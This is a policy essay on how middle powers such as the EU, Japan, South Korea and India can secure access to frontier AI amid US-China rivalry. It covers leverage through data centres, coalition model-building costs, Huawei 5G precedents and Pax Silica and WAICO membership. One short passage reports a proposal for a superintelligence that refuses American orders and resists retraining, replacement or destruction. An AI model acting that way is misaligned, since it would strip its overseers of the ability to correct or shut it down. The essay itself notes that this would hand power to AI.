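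*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a formal model that suggests why it helps a state to have some AI capability of its own. In the model, a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the prize for coming first is large, the pact is self-enforcing only if the gap between the two is in a middle range. A plausible reason is that a laggard too far behind has nothing to give up. This is an argument for a middle power to keep a developer like Mistral in business, even if the country imports most of its AI.

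Washington might restrict access to its AI models long before it wins the AI race. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes two American aims. A government preparing for war with China would guard its best models, even from third countries that might leak them, while one seeking economic dominance would sell them widely. The same administration can do both. In late June 2026, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica while Washington was restricting their access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). They agreed to help with supply chains before they had secured access to the models.

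### What could bind a much stronger state?

Contracts protect importers from some risks but not the worst one. Leicht distinguishes three risks. First, a supplier may raise its prices, which a customer can resist by keeping the ability to switch. Second, it may divert scarce computing power to its own projects, as an oil exporter cuts production. Nobody can stockpile AI services, so the best protection is to buy from data centres in several countries. Third, the supplier's government may end access altogether. A private contract cannot prevent that, because the company has to obey its government, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A treaty would bind Washington more firmly, but no court could force it to comply. A June 2026 workshop described in Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* concluded that without trust, "assurances are secondary to mutual leverage".

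**Local data centres** give a host some leverage. Leicht proposes "compute for access" agreements, in which AI companies get sites for their chips and the host's government and firms get guaranteed service. The host can tax and inspect the buildings, and in a crisis it could cut off their electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this leverage with that of oil exporters and think that even a single-digit percentage of world capacity would be enough to do real harm. But the chips and model updates would still come from abroad, and an American company could keep its newest model at home. The United States could also spread its data centres across so many hosts that no single host had much leverage. It has a military reason to spread them too, since Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

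**Shareholdings** are a weaker way to secure access. Forethought suggests that middle powers make huge investments in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. A British fund with 10% of an American developer would receive 10% of any dividends, which could help Britain if AI moved profits and tax revenue to the United States. But if Washington ordered the developer to cut off British users, the company would have to obey, regardless of who owned its shares.

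**Mutual dependence** involves the American government as well as the companies. Leicht recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea take on work that will still be a bottleneck when intelligence is cheap, such as making robots or testing and producing new medicines. AI makes this work more valuable, at least until it helps the United States do the same work at home.

Threats from these countries would take effect much more slowly than an American cut-off. If the Netherlands and South Korea stopped supplying the American chip industry, existing data centres would keep running, because operators replace their chips only every three to six years. The embargo would slow growth, which would harm the United States badly if China was about to overtake it, but much less if it was far ahead. Stanford FSI adds that a country may be able to use this kind of leverage only once, because its customers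 will then look for other suppliers.

Forethought's most drastic remedy is kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. These could in principle restrain even a very strong state, but the United States would have to accept them while it still needed its allies and leave them in place afterwards. It would also have to believe that an ally such as Japan would attack the country that defends it.

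The essay's fallback is a **superintelligence that refuses to help** the United States crush other countries. Forethought acknowledges that this restriction would have to survive American attempts to retrain the system, replace it or bomb its data centres, so Washington would be permanently handing military and political power to AI. Allies would also find it very hard to verify that Washington had done this.

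**Encrypted local copies** require less of the leader. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces agreed rules. An American company could then send its model to Japan in a form that only particular chips there could decrypt. Japan could use the model privately, and the rules could make its access irrevocable. The company would know that nobody could copy the model or remove its safeguards. The hardware still needs a lot of development. Japan would also have to check the terms carefully, because the design allows chips to stop working unless they install regular updates, and whoever controlled the updates could end Japan's access.

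Even a perfect local copy of a model would become outdated, so a partner would need the next model too. It could release each shipment of chipmaking equipment only after the newest model was running in its own territory. Neither side would then have to trust the other for longer than one shipment. The arrangement would last as long as the United States needed the next delivery.

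## What is the case for building a counterweight?

A state that joins a leader keeps its access to AI only while the leader needs something from it. Supporters of a counterweight want AI that neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw. A government can build its own models and data centres, which is internal balancing. It can build a frontier model jointly with other states, which is external balancing. Or it can share capacity with other states in only a few layers of the AI stack and keep importing the rest, which falls between balancing and hedging.

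### National programmes

Japan has put most of its effort into one consortium. A state development agency selected Noetra, whose research partners include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, to build models for robots, factories, transport and hospitals. Its roadmap schedules a model that handles many kinds of input for around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots for around 2030. South Korea instead makes domestic consortia compete for public support in its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. Four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models. Brookings considers this striking given South Korea's resources, although the models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

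Both countries rely on American processors, even though South Korea makes much of the memory that goes into them. India also buys its AI processors abroad. It had installed about 34,000 for shared use and was aiming for 100,000 by the end of 2026, according to *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026).

National programmes like these train engineers and give a country something to fall back on. But they are too small to reach the frontier, and Brookings doubts that scattered projects costing a few billion dollars each will change the strategic balance.

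### A coalition at the frontier

Pooling the computing power that middle powers already have would not be enough either, and a coalition would have to build most of what it needs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an earlier proposal, put the computing capacity of the G7 countries other than the United States at about 7% of America's and a third of China's.

Days after the US government cut off access to Fable 5, Leicht (2026) set out in *The Moonshot* what building a counterweight would take. The plan departs sharply from Leicht's earlier advice to import frontier AI. *Import Imperatives* had warned that a country running its economy on its own models and computing power, as insurance against a cut-off, would be "broke by the time wartime comes around". *The Moonshot* starts from the more pessimistic assumptions that the best models bring a decisive economic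 and military advantage and that Washington cannot be trusted to share them. If both hold, importing fails and the price of an alternative matters much less.

Leicht estimates that the project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation for voters, industries and host regions | $80 billion |
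| Staff | $65 billion |
| Computing power rented or taken over before the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Teams and technology from existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

Leicht admits that the computing figures could be off by a lot. Some smaller items also look doubtful. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the $3 billion set aside for electricity would run the 5–6 gigawatt data centres at full power for only about a year. The staff budget includes $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, more than twice the total of their stated salaries. Neither error would change the overall budget much, because chips and data centres account for more than half of it. Delay would change it more. Leicht told Reed (2026) that every six months of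 waiting adds about $100 billion, so a launch in December 2026 would cost around $600 billion.

The coalition could afford this. Even if the European Union paid the original $500 billion alone, it would spend about 0.7% of its annual output each year for four years. Finding a treasury willing to pay is harder, since the project has no clear customers at the start and may never earn the money back.

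The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would invite the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea but doubts that they would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Walt's balance-of-threat theory would predict this of Japan and South Korea. Other countries could pay for access at a lower level, without a vote.

A small group of leading researchers would run the project like a private AI company. It would absorb teams from Mistral and Cohere but not their management, because neither company has reached the frontier. Each government would appoint a senior official, or "czar", to deal with the company and keep civil servants out of its technical work. Their treasuries would take on the early risk in return for owning the company, and could sell shares later if it succeeded. Leicht thinks the company might deploy a frontier model within two years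 of launch if things went well.

Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen and still prefers integration with the United States. By October 2026 Leicht was recommending that Europe build industrial AI on American frontier models. The competition economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls that a recipe for "further capture".

### Is second place worth having?

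Leicht rejects cheaper versions of the project. If Washington withholds its best models, a company a few months behind can no longer study them and will fall further back. If Washington keeps selling them, importing is cheaper than running a follower. Either way, a government gets little protection for its money. This position is also a change from *Import Imperatives*, which suggested keeping Mistral alive as a joint European fallback.

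The argument is weakest for short or partial cut-offs. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks in June 2026, and Anthropic's older models kept working. If Washington had withdrawn every American model for the same period, a country with its own second-rate model could have kept its ministries and banks running until access returned.

García-Herrero and Dutta base their plan on this possibility. They compare shared computing capacity to a spare wheel, which only has to get the car to the next exit. A group of states that can run its most important services during a cut-off can negotiate the terms of its return to its supplier. García-Herrero and Dutta therefore aim to make dependence reversible rather than end it.

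Whether an older model is good enough as a backup depends on how much the service gains from a frontier model. A tax office could probably manage for months with an older model, but a cyber-defence agency facing attackers with frontier models might not manage for a week. Leicht's objection holds in the second case.

### Sharing selected layers

García-Herrero and Dutta call their approach coordinated specialisation, in which each state contributes what it already does best, under rules agreed in advance. They rate seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and on seven means of governing AI, such as testing systems and setting conditions for market access. The EU leads on five of the seven means of governance but rates as "minimal" or "emerging" on nine of the eleven layers. Taiwan has the world's leading chip factories but the lowest rating on every means of governance.

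In the proposed coalition, the EU would supply rules and lithography machines, Taiwan chip production, South Korea memory, Japan arrangements for sharing data across borders, and India its experience with digital identity and payment systems for a billion people. The partners would sign an agreement on data, audits, intellectual property and disputes before building anything. Otherwise, a state that supplied computing power under rules set by one partner would only have replaced one foreign power's control with another's.

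The list has a gap in chip design. The most advanced AI processors that Taiwan makes are mostly American designs, and Taiwan could not supply them to the coalition against Washington's wishes. The shared computing capacity would therefore be largely American chips. That is acceptable for a backup, because installed chips keep working after an export ban, but the coalition could not expand its capacity during a long dispute.

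Brookings proposes a more commercial version, which it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would share large training runs, computing power, testing and some data, while companies and governments built their own applications on top. The plan concentrates on physical and industrial AI, which controls robots, vehicles and machinery. American companies are less entrenched there than in chatbots and office software.

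China is already strong in industrial robotics, with about 2 million robots in operation, 4.5 times as many as Japan, and middle powers cannot beat it on price. Brookings proposes that they specialise in hospitals, electricity grids, railways, ports and telecoms, where a regulator may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is. Japan would contribute Noetra, robots, sensors and precision engineering. South Korea would contribute memory chips, telecoms and competitive models, and Europe would contribute finance, a large market and industrial customers. A few governments and companies could start with a joint project based on Noetra's work and admit others later.

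Under joint procurement, the most original part of the plan, participating governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in areas such as telecoms and defence. Japanese and South Korean companies could bid for European contracts, and European companies could bid for Japanese and South Korean ones. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so half a percent of that would be €10 billion. A supplier can borrow against a firm order, as Airbus did with its launch orders, and every system it installs produces data for improving the next.

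World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so Brookings would rely on the rules' security exceptions. A hospital required to buy from the coalition may also get a worse system, which is Leicht's main objection to protecting national AI companies. That objection is weaker if the hospital would have rejected the cheaper Chinese system anyway.

Brookings estimates that a credible attempt at modular sovereignty would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, which may not be far below Leicht's figure. But governments could fund it in stages. A shared model for railway maintenance would be useful even if the partners never built anything else, whereas completing only half of Leicht's project would produce another AI developer that trails the leaders.

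### What have governments paid for?

The EU's gigafactories are the largest shared programme under way. On 30 July 2026 the EU's joint supercomputing body opened a tender for up to seven of them. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, the seven would have at least 600,000 chips, a fifth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) reports that the planned investment is about €30 billion, up to €10 billion of it public, but that most of the money is not guaranteed and the chips will still come from America.

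The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion to AI gigafactories, which participating states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Governments will spend this money on computing time once the sites are running, so private investors have to finance construction. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment.

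| Programme | Advanced chips | Estimated cost | Funding so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition frontier model (Leicht) | 3 million | $500 billion | None, it is only a proposal |
| EU gigafactories | At least 600,000 | €30 billion ($35 billion) | €1 billion from the EU, at least matched by states |
| Noetra | About 27,500 | About $2.5–2.8 billion at Leicht's cost per chip | Investment from 44 companies and organisations |

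The EU and its member states have firmly committed about €2 billion, less than 0.5% of what Leicht's project would cost.

The two larger budgets imply very different prices per chip, about $58,000 for the gigafactories, including the buildings, and $92,000–100,000 for Leicht's data centres. Leicht's whole project would cost less than $400 billion at the European price, and the gigafactories would need $55–60 billion at Leicht's, which is more than the EU has budgeted. The actual price may lie in between, because Leicht allows for inexperience and a tight market, while the European Commission describes its estimate of €4–5 billion per site as a minimum.

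Gigafactories also need customers for the computing time that governments do not buy. The tender allows large American cloud companies to be major early customers, and the services they run there may be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. This makes the sites easier to finance, but Europeans could end up building data centres for the companies they want to depend on less.

Brookings suggests joint stockpiles of chips, support for the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus and for Samsung, and simpler domestic chips for running industrial models. It concedes these measures would not close the gap at the frontier, but they could keep any one government from halting the coalition's most important systems.

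### Slow starts

The gigafactory programme has already slipped. The Commission announced its investment plan in February 2025, and the tender was originally due to close on 12 November 2026. Brussels moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often bid at the last moment, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of their level of interest. The next delay is more informative because it happened when member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures. In November the organisers moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027 for this reason, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

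The sites should open within 18 months of selection, so even on schedule they would open about three and a half years after the announcement. Leicht replies that governments can act quickly in a crisis and points to Germany, which built terminals for imported gas within 10 months in 2022. But Germany could make that decision alone, while the gigafactories need several governments to find money at the same time. A crisis would speed that up only if all of those governments agreed that there was one.

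### Free-riding

A country may prefer to share the benefits of a counterweight while others pay for it. Even if a coalition refuses to sell its model to outsiders, they still benefit when a new competitor forces American companies to lower their prices and makes American threats less frightening.

Suppose seven equal members share the $500 billion cost of building a model. The finished model is worth $110 billion to each member and $30 billion to a country that stays out. Each member pays about $71 billion and gains $39 billion, which is $9 billion more than it would gain as an outsider. Washington could therefore lure one away with favours worth little more than $9 billion. The other six would then pay $83 billion each and gain only $27 billion, so a second member would leave without being offered any favours. The last five would gain only $10 billion each, but they would stay because the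 project would collapse if another left.

The result changes if the members have already paid half the cost and cannot get it back. Each would still owe about $36 billion for a model worth $110 billion, and Washington would have to offer more than $44 billion to lure one away. If one left, the remaining six would still do better by staying. This is why Leicht wants members to hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start and to lose their shares if they withdraw. Getting them to sign is difficult, since a country that doubts its partners will be reluctant to pay first.

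Brookings would tie each member's access to its contributions. That works for computing time and shared models, but not for benefits that reach outsiders. García-Herrero and Dutta acknowledge another form of the problem, in which a member with enough computing power for its own emergencies may withhold the rest from the pool while it still benefits from the coalition's bargaining power. They recommend binding commitments and shared measures of progress, but admit that these may not be enough.

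### Who hosts and who profits?

An informal call for gigafactory proposals drew 77 responses covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to The Good Lobby (2026). The tender will fund at most seven projects. heise online's *Selection process for AI gigafactories* reports that the German companies SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Siemens, Ionos and the Schwarz Group tried to prepare a joint application but disagreed about the concept, and that several consortia submitted competing applications.

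Leicht proposes spreading data centres and offices among the members, so that each gets some jobs and tax revenue and no single country can shut the project down. Spreading them also lowers pooling efficiency, the share of the partners' combined strength that remains when they cooperate. Brookings proposes that members approve large allocations by supermajority, so that no country can hold out for a better deal, and that specialists make the technical decisions.

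Advocates of all these plans cite Airbus, the European aircraft maker whose partner countries each built different parts of its planes. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that spent years on standards and pilot projects without producing a rival to the American cloud companies. Airbus had its own budget, binding orders from customers, and responsibility for delivering a product, while Gaia-X had little capital and nobody responsible for delivering one. But García-Herrero and Dutta caution that Airbus was unusually successful for a joint industrial project. It also sold aircraft that stayed in service for decades, so a late start did less damage than it would in AI, where a model can be out of date within a year.

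### Punishment before the coalition is strong

The United States could stop the coalition early by refusing to license chips. American companies could also refuse to sell it the AI agents that now do much of the programming in leading laboratories. Leicht notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Washington could also retaliate outside AI, with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence with Europe, including on Ukraine. Leicht told Reed that no AI policy can solve the problem of retaliation outside AI, and that the Europeans would need more power in general.

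To protect the project's supply of chips, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked sales to the project, the coalition would restrict exports of lithography machines and raw materials to the American supply chain, along with memory chips if South Korea joined. Nvidia would have reason to lobby Washington to keep the sales going, because the restrictions would hurt it directly and it likes having many customers. The coalition would ask only that the United States keep selling chips, which is easier to grant than access to its best models. Leicht also expects American officials to tolerate the project as long as they do not believe it will succeed.

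The shield has two weaknesses. It relies partly on South Korean memory and Japanese materials, but Leicht expects both countries to stay out. American officials would also stop dismissing the project once it produced good models, and it would still need more chips at that point. By then the project would own the chips already delivered, so the most dangerous period is the first year or two, before many have arrived.

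Brookings, by contrast, advises against using supply-chain positions as threats, because threats would provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. It recommends presenting the effort as a way to make supply chains more resilient, and preparing for pressure with stockpiles, several suppliers and software that can move between them. Washington has less reason to punish a shared model for hospitals than to punish a rival to Fable. But a draft State Department letter suggests that even modest projects might conflict with membership of Pax Silica.

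In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj suggests forming the coalition first and using its combined supply-chain positions to bargain for access to American models. If that worked, the members would save $500 billion. If it failed, they would have learned at little expense whether they could stay united, and could use the same alliance to build their own model. The Netherlands' monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines has brought it more pressure from the United States than influence over it, because Washington can retaliate over defence, finance and trade. guywj thinks several countries acting together could resist that pressure better, though nobody has tried it.

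Bargaining before building is the better order if the members are unsure of one another, but it could weaken the threat that protects their project. Once they threaten to withhold machines and materials, American companies will start looking for other suppliers. If the talks then fail, the coalition will begin its own project with less protection.

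## What have states chosen so far, and which theory explains it?

Before AI, the dispute over 5G mobile networks came closest to a worldwide choice between American wishes and Chinese technology. Around 2019 the United States stepped up a campaign to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of other countries' networks, warning that Beijing could use the equipment to spy on them or gain control over critical infrastructure. Huawei replied that it was independent and could resist any pressure from Beijing. Almost every large economy had to respond, so the dispute offers more cases than AI does so far.

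### The Huawei precedent

In *The US Way or Huawei?*, Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023) coded how the 70 states with the largest economies, roughly the top third of the world, had responded by 15 October 2021. They scored each state from news reports, usually three or four per country.

| Score | Stance | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full use of Huawei, with no apparent restrictions | 18 | Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Hungary |
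| 2 | Open approach, with full use likely later | 23 | Brazil, Turkey, South Korea |
| 3 | Considerable restrictions, or operators that chose other suppliers | 23 | India, France, Vietnam |
| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Japan, Australia, United Kingdom |

Despite the American pressure, 41 of the 70 states were using Huawei or leaving the door open to it.

Christie and colleagues compared three explanations. A state's response should depend on how much China threatens it if Walt is right, on its trade with each power if Hirschman is right, and on who protects it if patron–client theory is right. Patron–client theory comes from anthropologists who studied tribal chiefs handing out favours in return for loyalty. Among states, the patron offers protection, and its clients comply on the matters it cares about most, especially their policy towards its main adversary. A client may therefore refuse Huawei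 because it cannot risk displeasing Washington, even if it does not fear China.

The researchers used ordered logit regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts a state's odds of a more hostile score. Patronage had the strongest association with the score. The table gives the predicted chances for states at the lowest and highest values of each measure.

| Tie to the United States | Chance of full use: weakest tie | Chance of full use: strongest tie | Chance of a full ban: weakest tie | Chance of a full ban: strongest tie |
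|---|---|---|---|---|
| American troops in the country | 44% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| American share of arms imports | 31% | 8% | 4% | 18% |
| Alliance or partnership (no or yes) | 41% | 20% | 2% | 6% |

States with larger economies and military budgets were more likely to reject Huawei, while distance from Beijing made no clear difference. Walt thinks very weak states are more likely to give in to a threatening power, which fits the first finding. But weak states are usually poor too, and may have accepted Huawei because its equipment was cheaper.

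Of six measures of trade with China and the United States, only the share of imports that came from China had a significant effect. If the estimate is right, that effect is fairly large, since ten more percentage points of imports from China would more than halve a state's odds of a more hostile score. The lack of other significant effects is limited evidence against Hirschman, because the trade model covered only 52 states and included imports, exports and total trade, which overlap so heavily that their effects are hard to separate.

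The comparison between the patronage and threat theories has a similar problem. Christie and colleagues could not measure how aggressive each government thought China was, although Walt counts perceived intentions as part of a threat. They also tested each theory in a separate model. American troops are in Japan partly because Japan fears its neighbours, so the number of troops probably reflects some of the fear that the threat model left out.

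The scores are a snapshot from news coverage, and some policies soon changed. Turkey's main telecoms company signed a 5G agreement with Huawei in March 2022, and Canada moved to ban Huawei two months later. The researchers also found the two middle categories harder to assign than the extremes. The published coefficients seem to come from a version of the model with six categories instead of four. That probably matters little, because the extra categories only divide the middle ones and the researchers report similar results for both versions.

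Several states do not fit the pattern. South Korea hosts one of the largest American garrisons in the world but scored only 2. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also host American forces, and each scored 1.

### Why 5G may mislead

A state could refuse Huawei without buying from an American company, because Huawei's two main competitors, Nokia and Ericsson, are Finnish and Swedish, and neither Finland nor Sweden was trying to dominate other states. In AI, no third supplier matches the United States and China in quality, so a state that rules out Chinese AI usually relies more on the United States.

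The third option also makes the scores harder to interpret. A state could score 3 because its phone companies had given contracts to Nokia or Ericsson, but those contracts may have been ordinary purchases. Some of the 23 states in that category may therefore not have been taking sides.

Washington had little to offer in return for a ban, because no American company sold a complete rival 5G network. It mostly warned of what it might withhold. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said intelligence sharing and military ties were at risk. Such warnings work best on states that need American protection, so patronage should explain the responses well. In AI, the United States also controls the best chips and can use them to reward states it does not protect, so profit should play a larger part than it did in 5G.

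AI suppliers are also easier to combine, at least in the upper layers of the stack, so a government that had to either accept or reject Huawei may not have to make the same choice about AI models.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

The closest equivalent to a Huawei score for AI is a government's membership of the two rival groupings. The American one, Pax Silica, began on 12 December 2025, when the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom signed a joint declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth to sign, according to the Hudson Institute, and India followed on 20 February 2026. In June, the European Commission announced that it had signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counts 25 signatories by August.

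The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a list of shared intentions. Its signatories want to cooperate on everything from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models, to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration imposes no binding duties or penalties and does not bar signatories from joining another group. Washington has also attached projects to the initiative. In an interview carried by Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, mentioned $50 million for an AI logistics platform in Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines, and called the initiative "very flexible".

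A separate statement on AI policy had 35 signatories by August. It commits them to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Signing it is weaker evidence of alignment than joining Pax Silica itself, because a government may want light regulation for its own reasons.

In November 2026 ten members of Pax Silica went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out a common way to identify technologies and infrastructure that need protection, including technologies whose theft could give a hostile power a military advantage. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*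 (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the group an "exclusive small circle". All ten had joined Pax Silica by February and they signed at a retreat for founders, so members that joined later did not necessarily refuse to sign.

China's WAICO has a more formal structure, as an intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later,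 bringing the total to at least 34.

WAICO's aims are as general as Pax Silica's. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no duty to buy Chinese technology or refuse American technology. The material rewards also look small. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year among all of them. Many governments might join to get those places without taking on such duties, though few would change sides for them.

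Most states seem to have stayed with the side they leaned towards over Huawei. Of the nine states that joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration, six had restricted or banned Huawei by 2021, while South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had not. Ten of the WAICO members named in official and press accounts also appear in the Huawei study. Nine of them had accepted Huawei or not ruled it out (Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia, Cuba, Oman and Iran), and only Vietnam had restricted it. This continuity suggests that causes that change slowly, such as alliances, geography and income, matter more than the latest AI offer, but it does not show which of those causes is at work.

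### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan is one of the few states to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai for the ceremony that made Kazakhstan a founding member of WAICO, according to *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne.

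Both powers have reasons to court Kazakhstan, which has minerals used in AI hardware and cheap electricity for data centres. In 2026 its government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data centre valley". Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. The first figure is a ceiling for a planned project and the second is money invested in a single year, so they do not show that the Americans are more committed.

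Kazakhstan also wants different things from each group. Pax Silica could bring it technology partnerships, factory jobs and a place in AI supply chains. It hopes WAICO will give it a say in regional and global AI standards. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the opening of the Shanghai conference and praised China's leadership in setting up WAICO.

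Kazakhstan's membership in both Pax Silica and WAICO is close to a true hedge by Kuik's tests. Kazakhstan has not taken sides, and each membership pleases one power and annoys the other. Pax Silica's language on dumping and overcapacity is plainly aimed at China, while Washington regards WAICO as a competing project. Kazakhstan therefore does what Tarvia failed to do when it bought American chips and ran a Chinese model on them.

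Kazakhstan's weak point is its fallback if either side withdraws support. If Washington blocked further chip sales, WAICO could not supply replacements, and China has few chips to spare. If China cut its investment, Pax Silica does not oblige anyone to make up the difference. Kazakhstan's best protection is its minerals, which both sides want. But it is landlocked, and much of its trade has to cross Chinese or Russian territory, so it could not easily sell to the West against the wishes of both neighbours.

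Patron–client theory explains why Kazakhstan used Huawei freely, since it had no American protection to lose, but not why it joined Pax Silica, an American supply-chain group. Balance-of-threat theory also fits poorly. It predicts that a state frightened of its neighbours will either seek allies against them or give in. Kazakhstan shares long borders with China and Russia, yet it joined both Pax Silica and a Chinese organisation in the same summer.

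Profit and hedging both fit, and they are hard to tell apart while states can join rival initiatives without penalty. A government that wanted only profit would join every initiative that offered it something, then leave the less rewarding one once staying in both carried a large penalty. A hedger would accept some penalty to stay in both. Kazakhstan has described its foreign policy as "multi-vector" for decades, which makes deliberate hedging more plausible. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" but that Kazakhstan is in a "very precarious spot". The State Department has already said that trusted partners cannot also take a substantial part in a rival initiative, and a draft letter from the department includes the same restriction, so the penalties for belonging to both may soon increase.

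### South Korea, India and the Gulf

South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, and none is named as a WAICO member in official or press accounts. They reached that position in different ways.

**South Korea** depends heavily on both powers, so Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, classes it as a hedger. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and its companies Samsung and SK Hynix run chip factories there. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers that let both companies keep equipping those factories. Tran compares the waivers to financial options because they gave the companies time to adjust before making decisions worth billions of dollars.

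However, South Korea does not meet Kuik's definition of hedging, because it has taken a side as an American treaty ally and a founder of Pax Silica. The waivers are also poor insurance against the United States, which granted them and can revoke them, as the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might. South Korea is best described as an ally that insures itself through its memory industry and the domestic AI models its government is funding.

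**India** has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States and hosts no American bases, so under patron–client theory it has little reason to comply with Washington. But it has a disputed border with China, where soldiers from both sides died in 2020, and it placed considerable restrictions on Huawei, as balance-of-threat theory predicts. It joined Pax Silica as New Delhi and Washington were "resetting ties after a turbulent year", according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). The timing suggests that India also wanted better relations with Washington and the trade that comes with them, since the threat from China was much older.

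India does poorly on the second test for hedging. In AI diplomacy it promotes the interests of developing countries, which differs from Washington's priorities but does the United States no harm. India's AI choices look more like a cautious lean towards the United States than an attempt to offset one power with the other.

**The United Arab Emirates and Qatar** give the clearest evidence for the profit explanation, because they changed course while the United States remained their protector. American forces were in both countries in 2021, when both used Huawei without apparent restrictions. By early 2026 both had joined Pax Silica. Between those dates, Washington gained control over the chips they badly wanted for their planned AI industries. Fear of Iran is a less likely cause, because both joined before India did in February, and Iran struck data centres in the Emirates only in March. American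 pressure may have contributed, because Washington was pressing the Emirates hard over Huawei when the coding ended.

Oman chose differently and became a founding member of WAICO, as *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (Ameerudheen, 2026) reports. Oman has much less money for data centres than its two neighbours, so the American offer was probably worth less to it. That supports the profit explanation, although Oman has also long tried to stay on good terms with all sides. Saudi Arabia is in between. It has a deal for Nvidia chips, but its state-backed company, Humain, built its new platform on a Chinese open model. Tarvia has the same combination, which hedges only in models.

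| State | Takes no side | Opposite measures | Fallback | Theory that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes, it joined both groups | Minerals, but no second source of chips | Hedging or profit |
| South Korea | No | Few, and they need American consent | Memory industry and domestic models | Threat or patronage |
| India | Leans towards the United States | Few | Domestic programmes that rely on imported chips | Threat, then profit |
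| United Arab Emirates | Leans towards the United States | Earlier use of Huawei | Weak, because American companies run key sites | Profit |

### Can states in the middle act as brokers?

Tran describes South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", with real technical capacity and some freedom to choose partners. In Tran's view, they can use both to gain influence over the rules for AI as well as to protect themselves.

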